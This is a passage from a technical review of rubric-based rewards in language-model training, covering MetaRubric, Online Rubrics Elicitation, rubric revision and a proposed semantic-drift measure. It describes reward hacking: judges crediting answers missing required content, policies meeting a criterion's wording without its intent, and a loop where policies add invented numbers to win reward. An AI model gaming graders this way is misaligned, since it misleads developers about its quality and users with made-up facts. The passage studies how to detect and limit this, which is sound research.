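*MetaRubric* tests more directly whether a judge gives credit only when an answer contains what the criterion requires. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and used GPT-5.5 to delete the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion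 as met.

An answer that asks for the patient's location then gets the same score as one that only mentions regions. The evidence gate described earlier withholds the undeserved credit only if the judge detects that the content is missing.

### Adding and rewriting criteria during training

A rubric written before training can't cover every fault that training will produce. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation*, OpenAI's o3-mini compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, about eight per question. For example, if a rubric for a carbon dioxide test requires only that the answer say limewater turns milky, an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that doesn't, until a new criterion distinguishes them.

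The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept the criteria for their own test set fixed. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to a comparison model's.

| Rubric used in training | Own test set | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
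| Human-written, with fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| New criteria, compared with the original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| New criteria, compared with the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Training on the human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval score by 16 points, but adjusting for length eliminated the gain. The new criteria raised the score by as much as 8.6 points before the adjustment and by 2.4 to 3.5 points after it. They therefore seem to improve the answers, but by much less than the unadjusted scores suggest. The fixed general criteria lowered the score on the researchers' own test set but raised the adjusted AlpacaEval score by 2.3 points, almost as much as one version of the new criteria.

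The paper also gives a mathematical argument for adding criteria, showing that the error in the policy update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. But the proof assumes that the criteria in use are all correct, so the bound doesn't cover the error that a new criterion would add by rewarding something irrelevant. Like other methods that compare sample answers, the paper's method can't detect a requirement that both answers fail to meet.

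*MetaRubric* keeps the existing requirements and clarifies their wording. "Considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location," so that a remark about regional differences no longer qualifies. After each stage of training, a model proposes a rewrite based on the policy's recent answers. The system accepts the rewrite only if the judge then agrees better with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails, within limits that stop an optional criterion from outweighing a vital one.

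The 4-billion-parameter policy scored 13.0 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard with *MetaRubric* and 10.6 with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 13.3 without revising the rubric. *MetaRubric* beat Dr. GRPO by less than a point with the other two policies. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is uncertain whether revising the rubric helps more than changing the training algorithm.

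### Revision and stability

Once the rubric changes, rewards from different stages no longer measure the same thing. For example, adding a criterion for a repeat blood test with a weight of 1.0 would lower the reward of the 780 mEq answer from 0.32 to 0.27. The reward could therefore fall because the rubric got harder, or stay steady while the answers improve. GRPO doesn't need comparable scores, but a developer watching the reward curve can't tell whether the policy is improving. A fixed test rubric, such as the one in *Online Rubrics Elicitation*, solves this problem but requires grading every test answer again.

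Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops when the rubric and the policy change together. If the rubric generator wrongly treats precise numbers as a sign of quality, the policy learns to include more numbers, some of them invented, and the generator has more chances to reward them in the next comparison. The reference panel in *MetaRubric* guards against this, as long as the panel doesn't share the generator's mistake.

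It is also unclear whether a revised rubric is better or only suits the policy at that moment. *MetaRubric* reports that a new policy trained on the final rubric from the start scored 9.0, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO, and concludes that the sequence of revisions matters. In AMARIS, however, using the final rubric from the start produced nearly all of the improvement. The two systems differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the disagreement, but a rubric from the end of one run may not suit the next.

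### When the same words mean something else

A criterion's effect can change even when its wording stays the same. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift and identify three causes. The policy's answers may change, so that "factually accurate" has to distinguish between answers with small errors rather than large ones. The policy may learn to satisfy the wording without the intent, for example by using a tidy template that passes for good organisation. The judge may also change if the system trains it along with the policy.

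They propose to measure drift by having the judge grade the same reference answers throughout training. If s_0 is the set of scores on one criterion at the start and s_t the set at step t, then

$$\text{Drift}_t = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

A value of 0 means the judge still ranks the answers as it did at first, and higher values mean its ranking has changed. Nobody has yet tested this measure, and Shan and Shao leave each developer to decide what value should prompt action.

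The formula also seems to address only the third cause. If the judge and the reference answers stay the same, the scores can differ only through random variation, so the measure will stay near zero however much the policy exploits the wording. To detect the first two causes, a developer would need people or a stronger judge to check new answers at each stage and track how often the training judge gives credit they would not.
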